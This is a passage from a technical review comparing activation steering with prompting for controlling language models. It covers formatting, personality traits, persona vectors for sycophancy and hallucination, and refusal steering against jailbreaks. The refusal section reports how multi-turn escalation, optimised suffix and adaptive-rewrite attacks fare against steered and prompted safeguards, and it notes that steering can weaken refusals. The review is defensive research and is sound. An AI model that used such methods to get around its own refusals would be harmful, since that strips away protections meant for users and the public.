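The best version of PSR, which steers every layer, scored 0.871 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 with Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. Constant steering of every layer, trained in the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053, so PSR's separate strength for each token added less than 0.1. PSR on a single layer scored at most 0.618 and 0.900, below prompting on both models.

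PSR outscored prompting by putting more of the concept into its answers, though the answers were less relevant. On the 2B model, PSR scored 1.06 for concept and 1.43 for relevance, compared with 0.72 and 1.76 for prompting. On the 9B model, PSR scored 1.20 for concept and 1.74 for relevance, compared with 1.06 and 1.86 for prompting. A developer who cares more about relevance than about the concept might well prefer the prompt, especially on the smaller model.

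Heyman and Vandeputte tested personality with three traits from the persona vectors method: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly each set showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
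| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Constant steering, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant steering, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

PSR beat prompting on all three models, though by only about a point on the two Llama models. Setting the strength separately for each token helped a lot when steering one layer but hardly at all when steering every layer, where PSR averaged 90.9 and constant steering 90.2. Most of the improvement over a difference in means therefore came from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and applying them at every layer.

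Matching coherence makes this test fairer than most, but the judge had instructions to ignore whether answers were correct. The comparison therefore doesn't measure lost knowledge or reasoning, where Auto Steer did much of its damage.

### Formatting instructions

Formatting instructions are a more practical test, and a program can check whether the model followed them. The IFEval benchmark contains instructions such as "answer in lowercase" or "wrap the entire output in JSON". In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues tried to replace these instructions with vectors.

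Each vector is a difference in means between requests with and without the instruction, measured at the last token of the request. Scaled to length one, it gives a direction u. Stolfo and colleagues then chose the strength c for each token so that every token ended up with the same amount of the direction:

c = z̄ − h · u

Here z̄ is the average amount in requests that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 5, a token that already has 2 gets another 3, and a token that has 5 gets nothing. The strength varies from token to token only to even out the result, whereas a real prompt's effect is uneven.

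When the prompt contained no written instruction, the vectors raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% on four small models. Stolfo and colleagues also tried steering with the instruction in the prompt, since models tend to drift away from instructions as a reply gets longer. This gave a clear improvement on two of the four models.

Heyman and Vandeputte reran those vectors alongside PSR. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, with coherence out of 100 in brackets. PSR steers every layer when used alone and one layer when added to the instruction.

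| Model | Neither instruction nor steering | 2024 vectors alone | PSR alone | Written instruction alone | Instruction and 2024 vectors | Instruction and PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 (92.4) | 29.0 (86.5) | 69.0 (85.4) | 72.5 (84.6) | 81.7 (79.3) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 (94.3) | 39.1 (88.8) | 68.7 (90.6) | 66.8 (88.6) | 79.0 (84.0) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 (90.5) | 19.8 (89.8) | 61.1 (84.1) | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.5 (80.6) | 85.5 (75.5) |
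| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 (96.6) | 30.8 (96.1) | 71.9 (82.3) | 85.7 (94.8) | 88.7 (94.6) | 93.1 (94.6) |

PSR alone was far better than the 2024 vectors, but it beat the written instruction on only one model. This is partly because PSR learns one fixed behaviour, while five of the twelve types of format instruction include a detail that changes, such as the number of sections. Without those five types, PSR beat the instruction on three models but still lost on Gemma-2-9B, by 78.1% to 85.4%. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that for several instructions, training barely brought PSR's activations closer to the prompt's, which suggests that a single direction cannot capture those instructions.

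Combining PSR with the instruction worked best. On Mistral 7B, adding PSR raised compliance by almost 24 points but lowered coherence by 6 points. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised compliance by about 7 points with almost no loss of coherence. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and steering would have less to fix in newer models that follow written instructions more reliably.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, combine steering and prompting differently. Their method, DIRECTER, increases the model's attention to the instruction already in the prompt. At each step, it compares the model's top choice of token with and without this boost. It accepts the boosted choice only if that token is also fairly likely without the boost. Otherwise, it halves the number of boosted layers and tries again.

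The check matters because older methods of boosting attention had serious side effects. SpotLight, one of these methods, raised format compliance from 79.2% to 98.8% on maths word problems with a required answer format, but cut correct answers from 82.7% to 38.0%. DIRECTER reached 99.1% compliance with 86.9% correct. It also raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 73.5% to 78.8%, but slowed the model by about 16%.

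But putting a few worked examples in the prompt did just as well on the maths problems, with 98.9% compliance and 87.1% accuracy. Examples helped less on IFEval, where they reached 74.8%. A developer with one fixed format should still try them first, since they work on any model without access to its internals.

### Steering only at the start of a reply

Prompts and ordinary steering also differ in timing. An instruction comes before the reply, while most steering continues until the reply ends. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether steering could stop early. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies steering only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the first few tokens of the reply.

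The idea relies on attention, the part of a layer that lets a token use information from earlier ones. Each earlier token has a value, which is the information it contributes, and a weight, which determines how much that value counts. The output is the weighted average of the values. Appending a prompt token adds another value to this average, while steering an existing token changes that token's weight and value. A suitable steering change can make the existing token contribute what it and the appended token would have contributed together.

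Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they have weight 4 and contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20. A steered token with weight 4 and value 5 also contributes 20, so the average is the same.

Zhu and Zhu prove that such a push exists if some direction z changes the token's weight but not its value. In symbols, the condition is

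W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0

where h is the activation of the token doing the reading, and the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn activations into queries, keys and values. A query and a key together determine a weight. The proof first finds a push that gives the right value, then adds enough of z to correct the weight.

The theorem covers one attention head in one layer, with every other activation held fixed, and it leaves out normalisation and word order. Real layers have many heads, and the same push has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which no single push works for both. They also show that a match for one reading token need not hold for the next, and that longer prompts tend to make the match harder to preserve. In measurements on the open model OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch generally grew with the number of prompt tokens. The theorem therefore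 makes it plausible that brief steering can act like a short prompt, but it does not show that one token can replace a paragraph of instructions.

The reverse, finding text that reproduces the effect of a steering vector, is also difficult. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for such text. In a test on German with Gemma-2-2B, the best text placed before the prompt succeeded in about two-thirds of 30 cases.

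For their practical tests, Zhu and Zhu used ordinary difference-in-means vectors, because the push in the theorem is specific to one prompt and context. They tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. For each task, they used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

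Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and lost less accuracy. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but somewhat lower accuracy. The formatting result is the most surprising because the model writes its final answer only after reasoning through the whole problem, long after the steering has stopped. Zhu and Zhu do not know whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the words the model has already written.

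Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering controlled refusals and plain-text answers better. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, which would make the plain-text instruction harder to follow. But each prompt was only a sentence or so, while steering had dozens of combinations of layer and strength to choose from, so a few attempts at better wording might have made prompting work as well as steering.

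*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives detailed figures for a similar method, which trains a vector to act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The vector's strength is also learned during training, so the developer does not have to tune it separately for each vector. The table compares this method with a vector that acts on every token. The knowledge and maths scores are the percentages of correct answers on short versions of two standard tests.

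| Method | Gemma-2-9B: AxBench | Knowledge | Maths | Qwen2.5-32B: AxBench | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 74.0 | 93.0 | – | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 62.1 | 88.6 | 1.060 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Vector on every token | 0.886 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 0.982 | 39.2 | 6.9 |
| Vector on four tokens | 0.905 | 56.2 | 66.8 | 1.102 | 59.2 | 79.2 |

Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to do maths, but this loss did not show up in AxBench's score. Steering only four tokens recovered most of that ability, and on the larger model it also narrowly beat prompting on AxBench. Prompting still preserved maths ability much better, and it worked better on long inputs. On the maths test, where prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, prompting got a steering score of 1.47 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.08 for the four-token vector. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were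 1.33 and 0.58.

The two studies disagree about whether brief steering needs special training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* argues that ordinary vectors are hard to adapt for use on only a few tokens, while Zhu and Zhu got good results applying ordinary vectors to just one. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Once a reply starts with a refusal or a polite tone, it can continue that way without further steering, but getting a model to mention rental equipment in an answer about biology probably requires more precise steering.

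The good reason to stop steering early is to protect the model's accuracy. Brief steering also takes less computation, by a factor of 37 in this case, and *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* reports that the computation it needs does not grow with the length of the context. This saving hardly matters, because an ordinary steering vector adds only about 0.0002% overhead, according to *On representation steering*, a page hosted at Stanford.

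### Which activations make a good vector

The quality of a vector also depends on which activations go into it. A common method is to average the activations from texts that already show the behaviour. Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* by changing only which activations they built the vector from. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 target behaviours, including mentioning cats, sounding angry and refusing requests. A reply counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was readable.

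| Text that supplied the activations | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering vectors worked best when taken from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before the model has written anything, and worst when taken from the average over finished answers, even though those answers are full of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that one capturing what it has already written is much less useful. This may be one reason difference in means did so poorly on AxBench, where the training examples were finished replies.

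A finished answer can still be a useful source of steering vectors when the model has to sustain a behaviour, such as an angry tone. To compare vectors from just before the answer with vectors from text that included it, Ye and colleagues used tasks that end once the model has answered, such as giving the opposite of "big". The vectors from just before the answer steered far better.

A method called tail subtraction then improved the source of the vectors. For a vector about dogs, the full prompt contains an instruction, three examples, a final question and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The short prompt keeps only the final question and the unfinished reply. Subtracting the short prompt's last activation from the full prompt's removes what comes from the question and the unfinished reply, and leaves the push towards "dog".

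With simple averaging, this raised success on Gemma-2-9B to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples. Success rose from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best from a search over layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, prompts were still a better source than finished answers.

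Tail subtraction is essentially the calculation that Heyman and Vandeputte use to measure a prompt's effect, applied to one token at a branching point, where the model could continue in different ways. The two studies' findings fit together, since prompts act most strongly at these points and the activations just before them make the best vectors. But a good source doesn't guarantee a strong vector. Stolfo and colleagues also took their vectors from the last token before the reply, and these were much weaker than PSR.

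### What PSR adds to a prompt that already works

PSR learns a trait or a format from replies that a prompt has already produced, so training it requires a prompt that works at least some of the time. In a summary for general readers, Heyman and Vandeputte give three reasons to replace the prompt: finding good wording is hit-or-miss, malicious users can hijack the prompt, and a model can stop following it in a long conversation.

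The first reason has the best evidence. Because PSR trains only on successful replies, it can succeed more often than the prompt it copies, as it did with personality traits on Qwen2.5-7B. But a developer could fine-tune the model on the same replies instead. On AxBench, a carefully tuned LoRA slightly outscored PSR with Gemma-2-2B. *On representation steering* also estimates that running a small LoRA takes only roughly 0.4% extra memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

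None of Heyman and Vandeputte's three benchmarks tests hijacking. Other steering vectors resist it better than prompts do. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, prompting was the weakest method when requests included wording meant to suppress the concept. The most resistant vectors acted on every token at full strength, but they also reduced accuracy the most. PSR might be easier to defeat than these vectors because it calculates its strength from activations that the user's text can influence.

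The benchmarks also do not test long conversations. In the test with 1,000-token inputs, prompting held up better than both kinds of vector. Removing the prompt saves little computation, because a model can process a fixed instruction once and reuse the result.

PSR's gains are uncertain, and it requires access to the model's internals and a separate training run for each behaviour and each model. It seems most worthwhile as an addition to a written instruction when a small open model keeps breaking one fixed rule. Changing that rule from two bullet points to three takes a one-word edit to the prompt, but PSR needs new examples and another training run.

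## Steering for personality, mood and tone

PSR did better than prompting on personality traits but usually did worse on format. This suggests that steering may be better at setting a general manner than at meeting an exact request.

### One trait at three levels of detail

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) used a benchmark called SteerEval to test control of personality, sentiment and language features such as redundancy, each at three levels of detail. Level 1 sets what the model should express, level 2 how to express it, and level 3 the exact words to use.

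In one personality example, the model has to express autonomy instead of dependency. At level 1, it can do this in any way. At level 2, it has to do it through self-directed choice, presenting decisions as its own instead of deferring to others. At level 3, its reply has to include the word "self-authored".

Each domain has eight concepts per level, which makes 72 concepts across all domains. Every concept comes with 70 questions for training, five for choosing the steering strength and 30 for the final test. Each question has two answers, worded as similarly as possible, and only one fits the concept. A language model wrote the data and human annotators checked it.

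Xu and colleagues compared several steering methods with two kinds of prompt, an instruction alone and an instruction with three examples. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for concept, relevance and fluency, as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic means of these scores, averaged over the three domains.

| Model | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
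| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction and examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction and examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference in means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
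| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction and examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

At level 1, RePS matched a plain instruction on all three models, but a prompt with three added examples clearly beat it on Qwen and Llama. At level 3, difference-in-means steering did hardly better than no steering, and RePS did much worse than both prompts.

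Steering and prompting tied at level 1, but on personality with Gemma, steering made the trait stronger and the answers less relevant. Steering with a difference in means scored 3.16 for the concept, compared with 2.57 for the instruction, but its replies followed the question less well, at 3.28 compared with 3.83. PSR had the same trade-off on AxBench.

Steering also did better on personality than the averages suggest. At level 2, RePS scored 3.48 on personality with Gemma and beat both prompts. With the other two models, it beat the plain instruction but lost to the one with examples. Steering can evidently produce a fairly specific manner of speaking, as long as that manner can run through the whole reply.

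### Why exact wording is hard to steer

Xu and colleagues borrow their levels from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. They argue that narrower targets need deeper processing, while broad ones tend to give cleaner and more consistent steering directions. They think this helps explain why prompting easily beat steering on AxBench, where most concepts were narrow.

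The analogy with Marr describes the pattern more than it explains it, and level 3 has a simpler explanation. A prompt can contain the word "self-authored", and the model only has to copy it once. A constant vector strong enough to produce that word once also pushes the model towards it throughout the text. Autonomy can show in almost any sentence, so a constant push towards it does less harm.

Averaging makes this worse, because if the required word takes up two tokens of a 50-token answer, those tokens contribute only 4% of a vector averaged over the whole answer. RePS avoids some of this by training the vector on what the model writes, which is consistent with its higher scores at level 3. Increasing the strength did not fix the simpler difference-in-means method. For seven of the eight level 3 personality concepts on Gemma, the best strength found for it was the lowest setting in the results.

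The benchmark tested small models from 2024 on single questions, one concept at a time. Xu and colleagues do not claim to have found the best strength for every concept, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the collapse at level 3 is much too large for tuning on five questions to explain.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, from July 2025, apply a difference in means to character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Their main convenience, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is that the developer needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The procedure for sycophancy goes roughly like this:

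1. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "give your honest opinion", and writes questions that could bring out the trait.
2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The developer computes the difference in means between the two groups of answers.

Like PSR, persona vectors rely on prompts that already produce the trait. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, steering with a one-layer difference in means was much weaker than prompting. Persona vectors are more promising for removing a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident.

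Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a common task, teaching a model new facts. They suspected that this training would encourage hallucination, because the model previously had no reason to say either a new fact or an invented one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%.

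Chen and Arditi then tried two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level, about 20 on a scale of 100. Subtracting the vector while the finished model generated text worked at a strength of 2, but accuracy on the new facts dropped to 37%, and general knowledge, measured by MMLU, also fell sharply. Preventative steering worked at a strength of 1.25 and left fact accuracy at 79%, with MMLU intact. They call its side effects minor, though the model still lost about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have known.

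Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the model fits the training examples best when an activation has 5 units of the hallucination direction, and the activation normally has 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the other 3. If the developer adds those 3 units during training, the weights don't need to change to supply them, and the activation returns to 2 units when the developer removes the vector.

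Preventative steering does less harm to the model's general abilities than steering during generation, because it doesn't alter the finished model's activations. Steering during generation has to change them at every token, and the direction it suppresses may also help the model state unfamiliar facts. By the same reasoning, too much preventative steering should push the trait below its starting level. Chen and Arditi saw this when they trained on harmless medical data. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU.

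Later results are less encouraging. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data designed to bring out sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits to between 89% and 100% on the persona vectors scale. Even at the highest strength, preventative steering only partly suppressed them:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
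|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Coherence held steady and MMLU never varied by more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, so steering does seem to reduce capability only slightly. Suppression may have been weaker because the steering applied to one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered them all. Data built to elicit a trait probably also pushes the model harder towards that trait than a list of facts does.

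Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests, which MMLU does not measure. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Preventative steering against hallucination cut this to 4.4%, a far bigger change than it made to hallucination itself. But steering against sycophancy raised Llama's compliance rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run.

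Neither study tested whether putting a written instruction in the training examples might have the same effect as the vector. There is therefore good evidence that preventative steering works better than steering during generation, but none that it works better than prompting. It is also applied during training, so developers cannot offer it to customers as an adjustable control.

### The study of 512 concepts

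The largest test of steering towards personalities and moods appeared in *Science* in February 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that it covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of marriage or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for a place (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace).

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the study, describe how they extract a vector. They collect prompts with and without the concept. For the fear of marriage, half of the prompts would begin by telling the model to personify someone who has that fear. At each layer, they train a predictor f to tell the two groups apart from their activations, then measure which changes to an activation x would alter its prediction most:

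M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. If the gradients for two examples are (2, 1) and (2, −1), then M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Increasing the first number raises the prediction in both examples, while increasing the second raises it in one and lowers it in the other. The method retrains the predictor with distances stretched along the directions that most affect the prediction, and repeats the process. The strongest direction in the final M, here (1, 0), becomes the concept vector for that layer. Steering adds a multiple of each layer's vector at every token.

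Beaglehole and colleagues found that larger models were more steerable. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found that both steering and prompting worked better on larger models, but prompting improved more. Steering gave stronger control than prompting on small models, and the two were about equal on large ones.

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports the opposite trend for factual questions, where larger models had a narrower range of workable steering strengths. Both results can be right. A large model may represent a medievalist's way of talking more clearly, which makes the persona easier to bring out, and may also represent facts more strongly, which makes it harder to steer the model against a fact without making the text incoherent.

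The *Science* study reports that steering improved models' capabilities beyond prompting, and its co-author Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". Better performance on a task does not show that steering produces a more convincing mood or persona. The steering vectors also come from prompts, so a developer who wants a boastful assistant already has an instruction to try.

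The success rates also depend heavily on which token the activations come from. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which mark where the reply begins, and the study used one of them. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested the others on Llama-3.1-8B. It also tested choosing, at each layer, the formatting token whose attention to the concept instruction was highest. The table gives the percentage of concepts that each choice steered successfully.

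| Class | Token in the *Science* study | An earlier formatting token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 78.6 |
| Places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

Fears looked almost impossible to steer until the researchers took their measurement a couple of tokens away. They raised overall success to about 95% by also weighting each training prompt by the chosen token's attention to the instruction. A failed vector is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot be steered towards a concept. Steering towards moods worked most reliably across tokens, with at least 72.5% success from every one, which supports the idea that a broad tone is the easiest target.

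### Whether a slider responds smoothly

Goodfire's proposal to give customers style sliders assumes that equal slider movements have roughly equal effects. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Braun and colleagues, who steered 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The table shows average results for news summaries from the smallest Llama model. Positive strengths should make the text more cheerful or simpler, depending on the vector. A higher complexity score means the text is harder to read.

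| Control | Sentiment | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Strength −2 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| Strength −1 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| No steering | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Strength 1 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| Strength 2 | 0.79 | 5.40 |
| Prompt for negative or complex text | −0.30 | 7.19 |
| Prompt for positive or simple text | 0.27 | 5.00 |

Sentiment rises at every step, but about twice as much at the last step as at the others. Complexity falls as intended up to a strength of 1, then rises again. Individual summaries also vary a lot. At a strength of 1, sentiment averaged 0.20 with a spread of about 0.5 in either direction, so many of the summaries meant to be cheerful must have been gloomy. A customer who moves a slider sees one reply at a time and may not notice a change that is clear over 250 articles.

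Beyond a steering strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the requested tone, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for reading level. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. Invented facts are a serious problem for a summarising tool, because a fluent, cheerful summary with a made-up detail looks fine to the reader.

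Combining prompting and steering gave the strongest control. On Gemma 3 12B, a suitable prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. A sensible slider would therefore make small adjustments to the tone a prompt has already set.

Personality traits respond in a similar way. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B along three traits from the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality. Trait scores rose steadily with steering strength, but the researchers excluded settings that raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) by more than 50%. Someone therefore has to find the usable range of strengths first.

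*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that strengthening a trait made outputs more consistent and fluent, while weakening one made them more variable and slightly less fluent. According to *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models already score near the maximum for openness, so steering can raise it only a little. That study also found that prompts with a few examples produced the intended result in open-ended text significantly more accurately than a difference-in-means vector or fine-tuning.

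### Combining several traits

Each slider in a panel should also change only its own trait. Suppose the vector for extraversion is (1, 0) and the vector for openness is (0.6, 0.8). Setting both sliders to 5 adds (8, 4), which pushes the model 8 units towards extraversion when the user asked for 5. Hoppe and colleagues found that their own vectors for these two traits overlapped in this way.

Their remedy is to train the vectors in sequence. They obtain each vector by training a classifier to separate high and low examples of a trait. For the second trait, they mix ordinary activations with activations already steered towards the first trait at random strengths. The classifier then has to find a direction that works however strongly the first trait is steered. They repeat this for each further trait.

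One test of the method used a model meant to be more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

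Training in sequence clearly helped, and scores on two standard capability tests did not change, but perplexity rose by 46%, close to the limit the researchers had set. The separately trained vectors may also have been a weak baseline, since classifiers had produced some of the worst steering vectors on AxBench. The answers were single sentences of fewer than 15 words. The study also did not test a prompt asking for the same personality, so it gives no reason to prefer the sliders to a written character description.

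Beaglehole and colleagues added vectors together to produce replies that are both dishonest and in Shakespearean English. Those two qualities are largely unrelated, so they are easier to combine than extraversion and openness.

Overlap is probably common. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined vectors for 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B and estimated how many independent directions they cover, using

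(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

where σᵢ² is the amount of variation along direction i. If the variation were spread equally over 50 directions, the answer would be 50. The answer for the 1,036 concepts was 10.3. For a typical concept, about two-thirds of its vector lay within just six shared directions. The remaining third may be enough to tell concepts apart, but adding an ordinary vector for one of them is likely to move many others.

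Sequential training reduces the overlap but doesn't remove the limit on total strength. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the more traits are active, the less a developer can safely push each one. The safe range of a warmth slider therefore depends on where the customer has set humour and confidence. Testing every combination of five sliders with five positions each would take 3,125 runs. A single mood slider with a tested range, used alongside a good prompt, is realistic for a product built on an open model. If customers only need warm, neutral and brisk tones, three prompts would be cheaper to build and easier to check.

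## Steering a model to refuse harmful requests

A developer wants a model to keep refusing harmful requests no matter what the user writes. A user can argue with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or bury them under later messages, but cannot edit a steering vector. The vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained were often harder to override than prompts, but the task was only to keep a concept out of replies, not to refuse harmful requests.

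Refusing harmful requests is harder than avoiding a topic, because the model also has to recognise harmless requests that sound dangerous. The user's text still shapes the activations that the steering vector is added to, so a cleverly written request may outweigh the vector's effect. Anyone with the access needed to strengthen refusals can also weaken them, and *Steering Externalities* (2026) warns that steering for harmless purposes can weaken them by accident.

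### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested feature steering as a safeguard on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, where most of the team worked. The model already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer.

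The researchers looked for refusal features using a single prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. The researchers clamped each feature to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as fiction or role play. Only 13 of the 52 raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests. Feature 22373 raised it most, and it increased refusals for many kinds of harm besides weapons.

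The table compares two clamping values with a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to stop engaging with users who kept pressing it. The refusal rates are for Wild Guard. In the multi-turn attacks, another model started with innocent questions and worked towards a harmful request in up to ten turns. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
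|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

With the feature at 12, the model refused nearly every unsafe request, but it also refused two-thirds of the safe ones, and its MMLU score was closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to its normal score. The prompt was much less effective at getting the model to refuse unsafe requests, but it hardly changed the benchmark scores. However, the prompted model refused 55.2% of the requests in XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The model refused 45.6% of them with the feature at 12 and 21.6% when unchanged.

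The multi-turn result for the prompt is unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, 71.2% of attacks succeeded against what appears to be the same prompt. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of using an LLM judge, so it is unclear whether prompting or steering resists these attacks better.

The team's second-best feature allows a fairer comparison with the prompt on single requests. With this feature clamped to 12, the model refused 19.5% of safe requests, about as many as with the prompt, and 79.1% of unsafe ones, almost 10 points more. Clamping the feature also cut MMLU accuracy to 57.5% and GSM8K accuracy to 76.9%.

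Steering worked well against an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request. Clamping both features to 5 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 8%, while MMLU fell by less than 5 points and maths performance did not suffer. However, the strings had been optimised against the unsteered model. An attack that kept rewriting its request in response to the steered model's replies was much harder to stop. It succeeded 91% of the time without steering, 70% with the main feature clamped to 8 and 41% at 10. Clamping the feature to 12 cut the success rate to 10% but left the model nearly useless for other work.

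### Why ordinary answers got worse

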